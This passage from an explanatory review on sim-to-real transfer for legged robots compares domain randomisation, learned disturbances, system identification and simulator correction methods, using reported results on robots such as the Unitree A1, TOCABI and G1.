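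2. They train a second policy with randomisation. At each step it receives, besides its usual inputs, the action the ideal policy would take and the observation that the network predicts would follow.

The extra inputs, called an imagined transition, show the second policy how the robot would move if nothing disturbed it. The policy does not have to use them. The network also estimates its uncertainty, and the method shrinks the prediction towards zero as that uncertainty grows, so an unreliable prediction has less influence.

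Compared with ordinary randomised training, the new method reduced the squared error in linear speed in simulation from 0.170 to 0.120 on smooth slopes, from 0.387 to 0.162 on rough slopes and from 2.371 to 0.992 on stairs. Turning was slightly less accurate on stairs. The reported improvement on scattered obstacles is larger still but doubtful, because the new method's linear speed and turning errors there are identical to those for smooth slopes, which suggests a copying mistake.

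The method also had lower error on a real Unitree A1 in five tests, including walking on grass and carrying 3 kg, with ten trials per test. In simulation, the robot withstood over 300 more of 2,000 random pushes. These results are good evidence that a policy can become more accurate without becoming fragile. The reason is less clear, because removing the ideal action from the inputs made no significant difference under familiar conditions and mattered only with unfamiliar loads. The ideal policy also trains in a single fixed simulator, so it could learn an exploit and pass it on as an example of good walking.

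Cha and colleagues replace most of the randomisation with disturbances from small neural networks. Each network has random weights and turns the robot's state into extra joint torques, which can imitate effects such as springy joints that the simulator has no setting for. Only half the simulated robots receive them, so the policy also learns to walk undisturbed. Its error in forward speed was 0.134 m/s, compared with 0.201 m/s for ordinary randomisation. On a soft gym mat, the real TOCABI robot, with heavier feet and extra batteries, fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomisation and stayed up with every policy trained with the network disturbances.

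### Replacing margins with measurements

Measuring the robot, as Miller and colleagues did with Spot, can make a margin unnecessary. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates a robot's mass, balance and motor strength from recordings of its motion. The method simulates many candidate sets of values in parallel and keeps those that best reproduce the recording. It then chooses new walking commands whose predicted motion depends most on the unknown values, records the robot again and refines the estimate.

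Their motor model is

delivered torque = κ × tanh(commanded torque / κ)

where κ is fitted to each type of joint. With κ = 30 N·m, a command of 15 N·m delivers 13.9 N·m and a command of 60 N·m delivers 28.9 N·m. The model therefore takes away little torque in gentle motion and a lot in violent motion. The team reports improvements of 42 to 63% over other methods on tasks that include precise jumps by a Unitree Go2 carrying a third of its own weight.

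Gao and colleagues correct the simulator's commands instead of its parameters. They record the robot's attempts at a motion, replay the same commands in simulation and train a second network to adjust them until the simulated motion matches the real one. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. They then train the original policy further in the corrected simulator. The resulting policies followed agile motions more closely than ones trained with randomisation or fitted parameters.

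*Contact-UAN* comes closest to directly comparing margins with measurements. It trained one set of G1 policies with randomised robot parameters, and another without that randomisation but with a motor correction learned from 6.5 minutes of real walking. The running policy from the second set used 20% less torque at similar speeds and reached 3.13 m/s when told to run at 3 m/s. *Contact-UAN* still randomised the terrain, ground friction and pushes, because a recording of one robot on one floor can't capture how these vary. It also needed randomisation to train the walking policy used to collect the 6.5 minutes of data.
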